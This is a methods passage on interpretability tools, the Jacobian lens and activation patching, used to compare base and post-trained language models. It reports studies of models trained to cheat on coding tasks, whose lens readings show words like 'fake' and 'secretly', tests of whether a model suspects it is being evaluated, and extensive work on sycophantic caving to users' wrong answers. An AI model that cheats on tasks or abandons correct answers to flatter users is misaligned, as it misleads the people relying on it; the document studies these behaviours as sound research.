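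Scoring letters is a better basis for comparing depth than scoring whatever comes first, because it gives both models the same kind of word to predict. Gupta and colleagues found that all the valid options rise to the top ranks in the first half of a model and that the choice between them comes later, so a high rank for "B" at a middle layer may reflect only the multiple-choice format. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the letter a chat model ranks first at the start of its reply often differs from the answer it writes out, so the analyst should also generate the full replies and check that their answers match the top-ranked letters.

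When answers are in words, the matched prefill described earlier ends where both models should produce the same noun next, so their curves track the same word.

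## What a lens shows on the user's own words

A chat model's activations on the user's words can differ from a base model's, even when both models read the same tokens and give similar answers. Pretraining scores a model on each token of a text, so a base model's activation on one word mainly helps to predict the next. Post-training usually scores only the reply, not the predictions a chat model still makes after each of the user's words. Its activations on those words can therefore represent something else, such as what the reply should say.

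The logit lens is a poor tool for testing this idea because it decodes every activation as a guess at the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation tends to make the model say them, either immediately or later in the text.

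### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens needs one matrix for each layer, which the analyst computes once per model:

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and each position $t$.
2. Use backpropagation to find how a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final residual stream at the same position and at every later position $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
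3. Average the Jacobians over all positions and over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from a source similar to pretraining data. To read an activation, the analyst multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own output step:

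$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. A small invented example shows what the matrix adds. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix scores "pain" by the first and "unsafe" by the second. At some middle layer the activation is $(2, 1)$, so the logit lens ranks "pain" first. Now suppose that later layers, on average, turn most of the first number into the second:

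$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 2.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian lens ranks "unsafe" first. Normalisation would rescale both numbers here without changing their order.

Averaging over texts keeps an activation's general tendency and removes effects specific to one context. Because the average also covers later positions, a reading at a user's word can include words from a reply the model has not started.

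*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens in the base version of Gemma 3 4B, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 of 34 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The model never writes "spider", so the word is an intermediate step.

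Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps. On a prompt whose intermediate step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, so it is unsuitable for measuring a convergence gap. Its useful readings come from the middle layers, since those from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise and those from the last few turned into the next-token prediction.

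### The same messages in two models

Gurnee and colleagues gave the same prompts to a post-trained Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". The researchers applied the lens at the word "is", which comes before the user asks for anything. The table gives this result with three others from the same comparison.

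| Prompts | Where the lens was read | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg of Tylenol | "is" in the user's message | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8000 mg of Tylenol | the same | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| Nine messages that mention a bereavement | best position in the user's turn | words of sympathy at or near the top | usually lower |
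| Role-play and drifting conversations | the word "Assistant" that opens the reply | "disclaimer" and "fictional" often rank high | neither ever ranks high |
| 40 concepts the model must not think about | any token of a sentence it copies | words starting with "fail" in 93% of trials, "damn" in 82% | 17% and 30% |

The two models gave similar replies in the Tylenol and bereavement examples, so the difference in what the lens shows on the user's words isn't due to the base model mishandling the format or being unable to give a helpful reply. Both models also received the same prompts, so the difference comes from the weights or the lens, not the template.

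In the bereavement messages, the user mentions a recent loss while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Gurnee and colleagues chose the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" in advance. At each token they took the median rank over the middle layers, then kept the best rank anywhere in the user's turn. The words ranked at the top in both models during the reply, but in the post-trained model they were already at or near the top during the user's message.

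Two other sets of prompts gave the same pattern. Ten prompts described a hazard, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Seven asked the model to choose something but keep it secret for now, and the target word was the model's own later answer. The three sets together contain only 26 prompts, and taking the best rank across a whole message gives each message many chances to score well. The base model had the same number of chances, so this inflates both models' results without obviously favouring either.

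The role-play reading is on a template token, where Danilov and colleagues also found role-play features in Gemma. Gurnee and colleagues compared the normal assistant with 40 characters and with 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifted out of character. None of the transcripts contain the word "disclaimer", so the reading can't be a repetition of the text.

The last row concerns words in the reply. The models had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied perfectly, and the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial for both. Neither "damn" nor any word starting with "fail" appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the post-trained model registers its own failure, but acknowledge that they might instead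 follow from the instruction itself. Comparing trials in which suppression fails with trials in which it succeeds would help distinguish these explanations, but these prompts produced almost no successes. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant to the task suppressed the concept much better than forbidding it did, so that wording would suit the comparison.

### Three places to read the start of a reply

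The choice of token also matters after the user's turn ends. Gurnee and colleagues measured this on a different set of models, which other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They used a normal baseline and three checkpoints from successive stages of that training, the last taken after safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten.

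| Position | What the model has read | What differs between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Colon after "Assistant" | the whole prompt | only the weights |
| Prefilled "I" | the prompt and a first word chosen by the analyst | only the weights |
| Average over the first 20 reply tokens | the prompt and part of the model's own reply | the weights and the words of the reply |

The words appeared most strongly at the prefilled "I" and more weakly in the average over 20 tokens. One prompt was a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers. At "I", the baseline gave "code", "request" and "prompt", while the three other checkpoints gave words such as "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately".

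Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tendency to deceive may be tied to the model's identity, which "I" brings up. More simply, the prefill also makes the model continue with a statement about itself, when a coding reply might otherwise start with "Here" or with code. Code tokens unrelated to deception can dilute the signal in the average.

The colon is the best choice for comparing models because the analyst adds nothing and the input is identical. *Silent Alarm* (2026) uses this position to compare how strongly models recognise danger, and notes that the method needs one forward pass and no generated text. The prefilled "I" may be more sensitive for questions about the model's view of itself. It needs a control with another opening word, such as "The", to show how much of the reading comes from "I".

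The words also appeared in the checkpoint that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet trained to cheat by reinforcement learning. A high rank for "fake" therefore doesn't show that the model is about to deceive anyone, because training on texts about a subject can be enough to raise the ranks of words related to it.

### Assessment, preparation or artefact

When the lens shows "unsafe" on a user's token, the word might reflect the model's assessment of the dose, early preparation of its reply or an artefact of the lens. The lens alone can't separate the first two, because it ranks words by their effect on the model's output, and "unsafe" is both an assessment of the dose and a word that a good reply would probably contain.

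Token order helps a little. At "is", the model has not yet read the user's request, so it can't be preparing an answer to it, though it could be preparing a general warning. The secret choices look more like preparation, since the word the lens shows on the user's tokens is the answer itself. Sympathy words fit both accounts, because the replies offered condolences.

The lens can also pick up words the model does not later say. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then prefilled its less preferred option. The word "BUT" ranked high just after the prefilled choice, much more so than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the prefilled option. "BUT" may represent an objection, or a reply the model was inclined to give but didn't.

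Content on the user's tokens can also affect the reply much later. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, then added the lens direction for one word, such as "lightning", to every token of the user's turn. In most trials, the word first appeared in the reply where the model reported the thought. This shows that later positions can use such content, but not that the warning in the Tylenol reply came from the word "is".

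The lens reading on identical words also changes with the question that comes before them. Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same passage. When asked for the passage's next word, the model answered with an adjective, but "adjective" never ranked high on the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" ranked high at three positions. A comparison between models therefore needs the same instruction before the words being read.

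### Could the lens create the difference?

Like the tuned lens, Gurnee and colleagues' lens may suit a base model better than a chat model because of the text it was fitted on. Comparing two doses of Tylenol partly controls for this problem. The post-trained model's readings changed from "safe" to "unsafe" while the model, the lens and the token stayed the same, so the activations must differ between the doses. The comparison with the base model lacks this control. "Applying the J-lens identically to both" could mean using one shared matrix or fitting a separate matrix to each model by the same recipe, and each choice can distort the comparison differently.

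Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured how badly a shared lens can fail. Dalton applied a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, to three successive post-trained checkpoints as they worked through additions. The activations came from layer 23, just before the model wrote a carried digit or the result of a column. Dalton decoded each activation twice, once with the checkpoint's own output step and once with the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the number that came next, where 1 is best.

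| Checkpoint | Carried digit, own output step | Carried digit, base output step | Result, own output step | Result, base output step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference optimisation | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final model | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An analyst who used the final model's own output step would conclude that the model had lost all trace of the carried digit, but the base model's output step ranks that digit second. The mismatch is severe at one token and almost absent at another a few words later, so a single correction for the whole text wouldn't remove it. The sample is small, with 30 carries chosen because they strongly affected the model's later predictions. Dalton also replaced the final normalisation and output matrix together, so it is unclear which causes the mismatch.

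A mismatch of this kind would be more likely to hide a relevant word than to produce one that fits the dose. It could therefore make one model seem to lack a concept, but it is a poor explanation for the "unsafe" reading.

The text used to fit a lens can change its readout even when the model stays the same. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares Jacobian lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text by applying them to identical activations. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed for only 1% to 10%. In one case on Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

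In that example, the two lenses agree on the concept and differ only in the word. To see how common this is, He and colleagues split each token's score into contributions from features of the output matrix. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most on 75%. Moving from plain text to chats is a smaller change than moving from English to Chinese, and its effect may be smaller too. Gurnee and colleagues restricted their fitting text in several ways, but none meaningfully improved how well the lens recovered known intermediate steps. That is reassuring about overall accuracy, but it doesn't rule out errors on particular template tokens.

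Averaging over all positions has a similar weakness, because a turn marker and an ordinary noun may affect later text in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. With chat data, this could give template tokens their own average Jacobian.

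### Replications on other models

An independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens results on GPT-2 small and medium, two old base models, failed. The test used 60 prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Implementation errors are an unlikely cause, because replacing the Jacobian lens's matrix with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients passed a numerical check. Fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens about twentyfold at early layers, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

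Given Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison, we would expect the Jacobian lens to do worse on the next token. It also did worse on each of the next five tokens of the text, which is more damaging because it is supposed to capture later words. However, the test didn't include unspoken steps like "spider", which differ from the next few words of a running text. The failure is a good reason to distrust the lens on very small models until it passes a test on them. It isn't evidence about user tokens, since GPT-2 has no chat format.

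Results on larger models are more favourable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added a word's lens direction halfway through each of 19 open models, which ranged from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, this made the word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. This confirms that the directions influence the output, although steering with one direction is easier than correctly reading a mixture of many.

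Anthropic also published outside commentaries on the method, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda's group fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open chat model, using only 25 texts, and reproduced several of the original experiments. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or a song, their lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Subtracting the directions for those tokens made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but they show the lens giving a plausible description of how a model reads a text, beyond guesses at the next word.

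Nanda recommends the lens for finding hypotheses but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them, because the averaging adds noise and some false positives are likely. This seems right. The Qwen replication supports using the lens on open chat models. However, it didn't test the base version of its post-trained model, so it can't show whether post-training makes words such as "unsafe" appear in the lens output on the user's tokens.

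### Controls for open models

The first thing to check is which checkpoint a published lens was fitted on. The lens in the spider example was fitted on a base model using 616 Wikipedia passages. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online tool for chatting with a model while viewing its lens readings, hides base-model lenses because they would be invalid on an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Some published sets, such as *jspace lenses*, include lenses fitted on instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models. Refitting a lens on a chat model with Wikipedia text, as in *Silent Dissent*, matches the lens to the chat model's weights, but the fitting text is still not chat.

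Other researchers deliberately use one lens for several models. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fitting a lens on the original Qwen3-8B and using it to read all the modified versions. Because the lens is the same, any difference in the readings comes from the activations, but the lens may fit worse as the weights move away from the original. Separate lenses fit each model better, but differences between the lenses can also change the readings. An analyst comparing a base model with its chat version should report readings from both the shared and separate lenses, and repeat the shared-lens reading with each model's output step, as Dalton did.

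To test the effect of the fitting text, the analyst can fit the chat model's lens twice on plain text and twice on conversations in its native template, using a different sample each time. Disagreement between two lenses fitted on the same kind of text measures the noise. Any further disagreement between the plain-text and chat lenses is an effect of the text. This is practical because Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten texts beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps. Fitting a lens on 100 texts for a model with 9 billion parameters took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one mid-range graphics processor. Each new lens should first pass a test with known answers, like the spider prompt.

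The comparison should give both models the same token ids and use pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as the dose. The analyst should fix the word list beforehand and subtract the score of unrelated words, since some tokens rank high everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues measured whether a model suspects a test by subtracting the average score for 100 ordinary nouns from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". The list has to cover every language the model uses internally. For Qwen3-8B, the study of false facts counted 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsehood.

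Separating assessment from preparation requires a prompt that calls for a different reply. For example, an instruction before the Tylenol message could ask only for a French translation. If "unsafe" still ranks high on "is", preparation of a warning is a less likely explanation. If it disappears, the original reading may have reflected preparation, or the model may assess the dose only when the task calls for it.

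Finally, the analyst can remove the direction for "unsafe" from the user's tokens and see whether the warning disappears from the reply. As a control, the analyst can make an equally large change along the direction for an unrelated word. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing a concept's direction in late layers made the model less likely to say the word under any instruction. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to fail when told to name something else. The analyst should therefore intervene in the earlier of the useful layers and check whether the reply warns the user at all, with or without the word "unsafe".

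## Patching activations between prompts and between checkpoints

An analyst can patch in a whole activation from another run, rather than removing one direction from the existing activation. The other run can use a different prompt in the same model or the same prompt in a different checkpoint. Chat templates make both kinds of patching easy to get wrong. Token positions may not correspond between the two runs, the model may normally write other words before the scored word, or one of the models may be unable to do the task in that format.

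### Building a pair of prompts

To find where a chat model represents the country in "What is the capital of France?", an analyst can patch activations between that prompt and one that replaces France with Poland but keeps the same template, system message, date and thinking setting. The two lists of token ids should have the same length and differ only at the country's name. If one name took two tokens and the other took one, every later token would shift by one position, and patching by position would copy activations from one template token onto a different one.

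The safest way to handle prompt pairs of different lengths is to discard them. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which examines how language models use parts of drug names, keeps only sets of prompts in which the names all have the same number of tokens and so do the full prompts, which left 168 sets. If lengths have to differ, the analyst can align the prompts segment by segment. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches the section headings of a structured prompt and interpolates between them. Chat template markers could be matched in the same way. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) instead describes adding padding tokens within each segment. Padding can change the model's answer, so the procedure then drops samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in absolute value.

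Patching only the last position avoids the alignment problem, because every prompt has a last position, but it shows only what has already reached that token. Patching between two prompts has no effect before the first token at which they differ, because their activations are identical up to that point. For example, Qwen3's prompts with thinking on and off differ only after the assistant's header, so swapping activations on the user's words between them changes nothing.

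The outcome must be a token that the model can produce at the scored position for both prompts. At the generation boundary, the model may predict "The" for both countries, so no patch would appear to matter. Prefilling "The answer is" makes the next words " Paris" and " Warsaw", which the analyst can compare if their first tokens differ. For a property of the whole reply, such as whether it follows a formatting instruction, one logit isn't enough. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes generating a reply of up to 4,096 tokens after each patch.

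Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a prefill to study how a user's opinion changes answers to multiple-choice questions. Every prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token named an option. They patched activations from a plain prompt into one where the user endorsed a wrong option, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

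$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the user's option. In a made-up example where $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after the patch, $R = 3/6 = 0.5$, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect.

This measure makes sense only if the unpatched model can do the task. Chen, Ying and colleagues therefore kept only questions that met two criteria. The model had to answer correctly when the prompt contained no opinion, even after they swapped the letters or the texts of two options, and at least one wrong opinion had to flip its answer. Laubrock excluded conditions from statistical comparisons if the model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers. The analyst should run such checks separately for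 each format.

As a control, the sycophancy experiment included a third prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the correct letter changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the last position from the plain run into this label-swapped run had almost no effect until layer 17 of 32 (numbered from 0), while patching into the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12. The logit lens showed all four options near chance until after layer 16, so the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the lens can decode an answer.

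The control also helped sort attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between positions. Some early heads had an effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Late heads had similar effects in both comparisons and probably retrieve whatever answer the model is going to give. Patching the four strongest early heads together reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%.

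### A base model that fails the task in chat format

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show what happens when an analyst doesn't check that the task works. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, where a cue is text that points to a wrong option without giving evidence for it. The cue could be a user's guess ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or an example with the wrong label. A model counts as caving if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

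They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the share of those questions on which each model followed the cue.

| Model | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
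| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make the first four models cave much more. In plain text, the increase reverses in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and the difference in Gemma-2-2B isn't significant. Only OLMo-2 still shows an increase, and it is no longer significant when the answers come from generated text instead of the letters' logits.

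The base models have low rates in chat format because they fail at the task. On a separate set of 383 items, chosen without looking at any model's answers, the Llama base model answered 48% correctly in plain text but only 3% in chat format, so it has almost no right answers to abandon in that format. The matched sets for the first four models in chat format contain only 31 to 51 items, and these are unusual because a base model got them right in a format it could barely use.

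The plain-text comparison has weaknesses too, because it doesn't measure the rate that users would see and its answers are harder to score. The answer read from the letters' logits matched the generated one on 94% to 100% of prompts for the tuned models checked in their templates, but on only 56% to 93% for base models in plain text. Gemma-2-2B, for example, often begins its answer with a line break. Every change had the same direction after rescoring from generated text.

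### What makes the base model follow cues in chat format

If the base model already follows cues in plain text, a little exposure to the chat format might be enough to make it follow them in that format too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin placed eight ordinary dialogue turns, unrelated to the cues, before each question. As a control, they put the same texts inside the first user message as question-and-answer pairs, without the chat role markers. Susceptibility in the table is the rise in the probability of the cued option, averaged over all 383 items regardless of whether the model could answer them correctly.

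| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct without cue | Susceptibility | Caved, among items answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | +0.31 | 77% of 183 |
| Base, chat | 3% | +0.06 | 0% of 11 |
| Base, chat, eight turns with roles | 25% | +0.14 | 46% of 97 |
| Base, chat, same texts without roles | 14% | +0.04 | 0% of 53 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, chat | 56% | +0.47 | 63% of 216 |

The turns with roles also helped the base model answer correctly, which could explain part of the difference. But on the 41 items it answered correctly with both versions, it caved on 19 with roles and on none without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 41 items come from only 11 questions. Gemma-2-2B caved on 7 of 42 such items with roles and on none without them.

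It is unclear whether the markers alone would be enough. With dialogue turns in which the user stated a false fact, the base model did not cave, but it almost never gave either the correct or the cued answer. The test therefore failed for the same reason as the original chat comparison. The ordinary turns may work because they show the base model what the markers are for.

A small amount of training had a larger effect. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on 200 generic, cue-free assistant examples. On 400 items where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caves, the resulting models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time in chat format, compared with 80% for the comparison checkpoint, which was trained on about 939,000 examples. On the 383 unselected items, susceptibility after 200 examples was 0.47, the same as for that checkpoint. Even training on 200 examples of code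 raised caving to 81–91%.

Cue-following in chat format can therefore appear without any training that rewards agreement, though post-training can still change its strength. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also compared checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage, using nearly identical templates, and found that susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests.

### Patching eight heads

To find the components responsible, Gupta, Zhang and Jin patched one attention head at a time. They replaced the head's output at the last prompt token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many wrong answers each replacement reversed, then patched the top eight together on other items.

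The eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the cue-induced errors in the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, pooled over four types of cue. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best eight reversed only 44%, so the effect is spread over more heads. When one type of cue was left out while choosing the heads, they still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors from that type in the two models tested.

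The eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also reversed 54% to 73% of the errors in the models fine-tuned on 200 generic examples, compared with at most 3% for random heads. In the base model given eight dialogue turns, a related set of six heads reversed 53%. Short fine-tuning and dialogue turns therefore seem to rely on heads that the base model already has.

Weight copying supports this. Putting the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a tuned model barely changed its caving rate, which went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. The copied heads still receive their input from the tuned model's other layers, so the difference may lie in the heads' inputs. Copying the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned model into the base model raised caving from 21% to 90%, which confirms that copied weights can change the behaviour.

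Some of the eight patched heads may write the answer rather than carry the cue, because patching a head that writes whichever answer the model has chosen would also restore the right answer. In Llama, one of the main heads is in layer 17, where Chen, Ying and colleagues located the start of answer retrieval using label-swapped prompts, and two others are in layer 15, before that point. A label-swapped control would help to separate the two kinds of head. The result also applies mostly to multiple-choice questions. On open questions, patching reversed only 16% of the errors in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama.

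### The same phrasing in different templates

Chen, Ying and colleagues compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its instruction-tuned version head by head. Their usual phrasing, "I believe the answer is (B)", wouldn't suit a base model because it relies on the convention that "I" means the user in one turn and the assistant in the next. They replaced it for both models with "The answer is (B)." and began the answer with "The answer is (". The wording was then the same for both, but the base model read plain text and the tuned model kept its chat template.

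| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among each model's ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned effect on base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Mean effect of ten strongest, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Mean effect of ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

The effects are values of $R$, so 0.116 means patching one head restores on average 11.6% of the difference between the plain and opinion runs. A slope of 1.33 means a difference in effect between two early heads in the base model tends to be a third larger in the tuned one. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training barely changes answer retrieval and amplifies the heads that carry a stated opinion.

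The overlap between the models is good evidence that post-training didn't build this mechanism from nothing. The amplification is less certain, because the template changed along with the weights. The late heads' almost identical effects suggest that the template doesn't distort the results in general, but it could still affect how the model handles a user's statement. Running the tuned model on plain text would settle this.

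The contrast between 0.116 and 0.051 probably also overstates the real difference. The researchers picked the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model and then looked up the same heads in the base model, so chance variation tends to inflate the tuned model's figure. The slope is less affected because it uses all the early heads.

These results are compatible with the drop in caving that Gupta, Zhang and Jin found for Llama in plain text. $R$ is a share of each model's own opinion effect, so a head can account for a larger share in the tuned model even if that model caves less often.

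### One prompt, two checkpoints

The experiments so far patched activations between prompts within one model. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from cross-model patching, which keeps the prompt fixed and takes the activation from another model. Both models need the same architecture and token ids, and their weights must have a common origin. Otherwise, the same direction in the residual stream may represent different things in the two models.

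Zhou used such patches to ask whether a change in a chat model's late layers works on its own. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth, then combined the early part of either the base model B or its descendant D with the late part of either one. Write $U$ for the residual stream that the early layers pass on and $L$ for the late layers. The outcome is a difference between two logits:

$$Y(U, L) = \mathrm{logit}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}(t^-)$$

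To choose the tokens, both models continue the same plain-text prompt until their top predictions first differ. At that point, $t^+$ is the descendant's choice and $t^-$ the base model's. The four combinations give two effects of replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$
$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. It is zero if the new late layers do equally well with either model's early state, and positive if they do better with their own model's.

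In five pairs of base and chat models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, $\Delta_B$ averaged +0.759 logits and $\Delta_D$ averaged +2.439, so $C = 2.439 - 0.759 = +1.680$. An analyst who swapped late layers only inside the chat model would attribute 2.439 logits to them, but the effect is less than a third of that when the same layers receive the base model's state. The swap made the chat model's token the top prediction in 22% of cases with the base model's state and 51% with the chat model's own state.

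Late layers can depend on early ones because they act on what the early layers wrote. Suppose the early layers write a signal of strength $s$, perhaps indicating that the user wants a list, and the late layers multiply it by a gain $g$. Let $s = 1$ and $g = 1$ in the base model, and $s = 3$ and $g = 2$ in the chat model. Using the chat model's late layers instead of the base model's then adds 1 when the early layers come from the base model ($1\times2 - 1\times1$) and 3 when they come from the chat model ($3\times2 - 3\times1$). The difference between these effects, 2, is an interaction that exists only because both parts changed, so it can't be attributed to either part alone. The late-layer swaps in the lens experiments may have had one-sided effects for the same reason.

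A large late effect doesn't have to depend on the early layers. OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, had a $\Delta_B$ of +3.430 and a $\Delta_D$ of +3.275 on mathematics prompts, and the interval for its interaction included zero. Its late layers worked about as well on the base model's state as on the state from its own early layers.

Two models can produce the same outputs while dividing the work differently. Zhou trained pairs of models on identical replies in four formats, such as JSON and reversed text. One model in each pair learned to produce the replies from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes. The interaction was 5.56 logits larger with the codes on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits larger on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, it was negative in five of the six trained models, so the result is about the difference between the two kinds of training, not the sign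 of the interaction.

Zhou's comparison on shared plain text excludes any effect of the chat template. Repeating it in chat format would require a base model that can do the task in that format, and Llama's 3% accuracy makes that doubtful. Comparing two post-trained checkpoints avoids this problem. For both Tülu-3 and OLMo-2, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved each checkpoint's susceptibility to a user's suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level.

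The first control failed in Tülu-3 because random sets of layers moved susceptibility by a similar amount when they happened to include layer 17, which contains one of the main heads. Twenty new random sets per model, drawn without the relevant layers, all moved it by less than 30%. The change can therefore act in the middle layers, but not only there.

Patching can also show which part of the prompt carries a change between checkpoints. Laubrock gave the checkpoints identical plain prompts, each containing a text followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written it, and exchanged activations separately for the text and the question. From the middle layers onwards, only the positions after the text transferred the effect of post-training. In earlier layers, the text's positions contributed in one of the two models.

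Loos and Eberle (2026) did something similar in chat format in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks and swapped the stored keys and values, which hold the information about earlier tokens that later tokens attend to. Habits such as always replying in German largely transferred with the stored prompt, but skills such as extracting records as JSON mostly didn't. Much of the effect came from a few tokens of the system prompt and template, especially the last prompt token. Loos and Eberle suggest that training stores behaviour at tokens that are the same in every example. An analyst who patches only the user's words could miss this change.

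### Are hybrid runs too unnatural?

Patching can put a model in a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution, and warns that this can activate hidden circuits. The patched model may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Combining two checkpoints seems especially risky, because their parts were never trained in that combination.

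Zhou ran several checks against this objection.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patching code disturbs the model | give each model its own state | original logits reproduced exactly |
| The two models use rotated directions | fit a rotation on half the prompts and test on the rest | interaction +1.609 before, +1.615 after |
| The split between early and late is special | move it from 40% of depth to the final layer | positive in all five pairs at every split |
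| The descendant's output step creates the effect | use the base model's output step | +1.704 instead of +1.680 |
| The shared text is unusual | use text that each model wrote itself | +1.51 and +1.49 |

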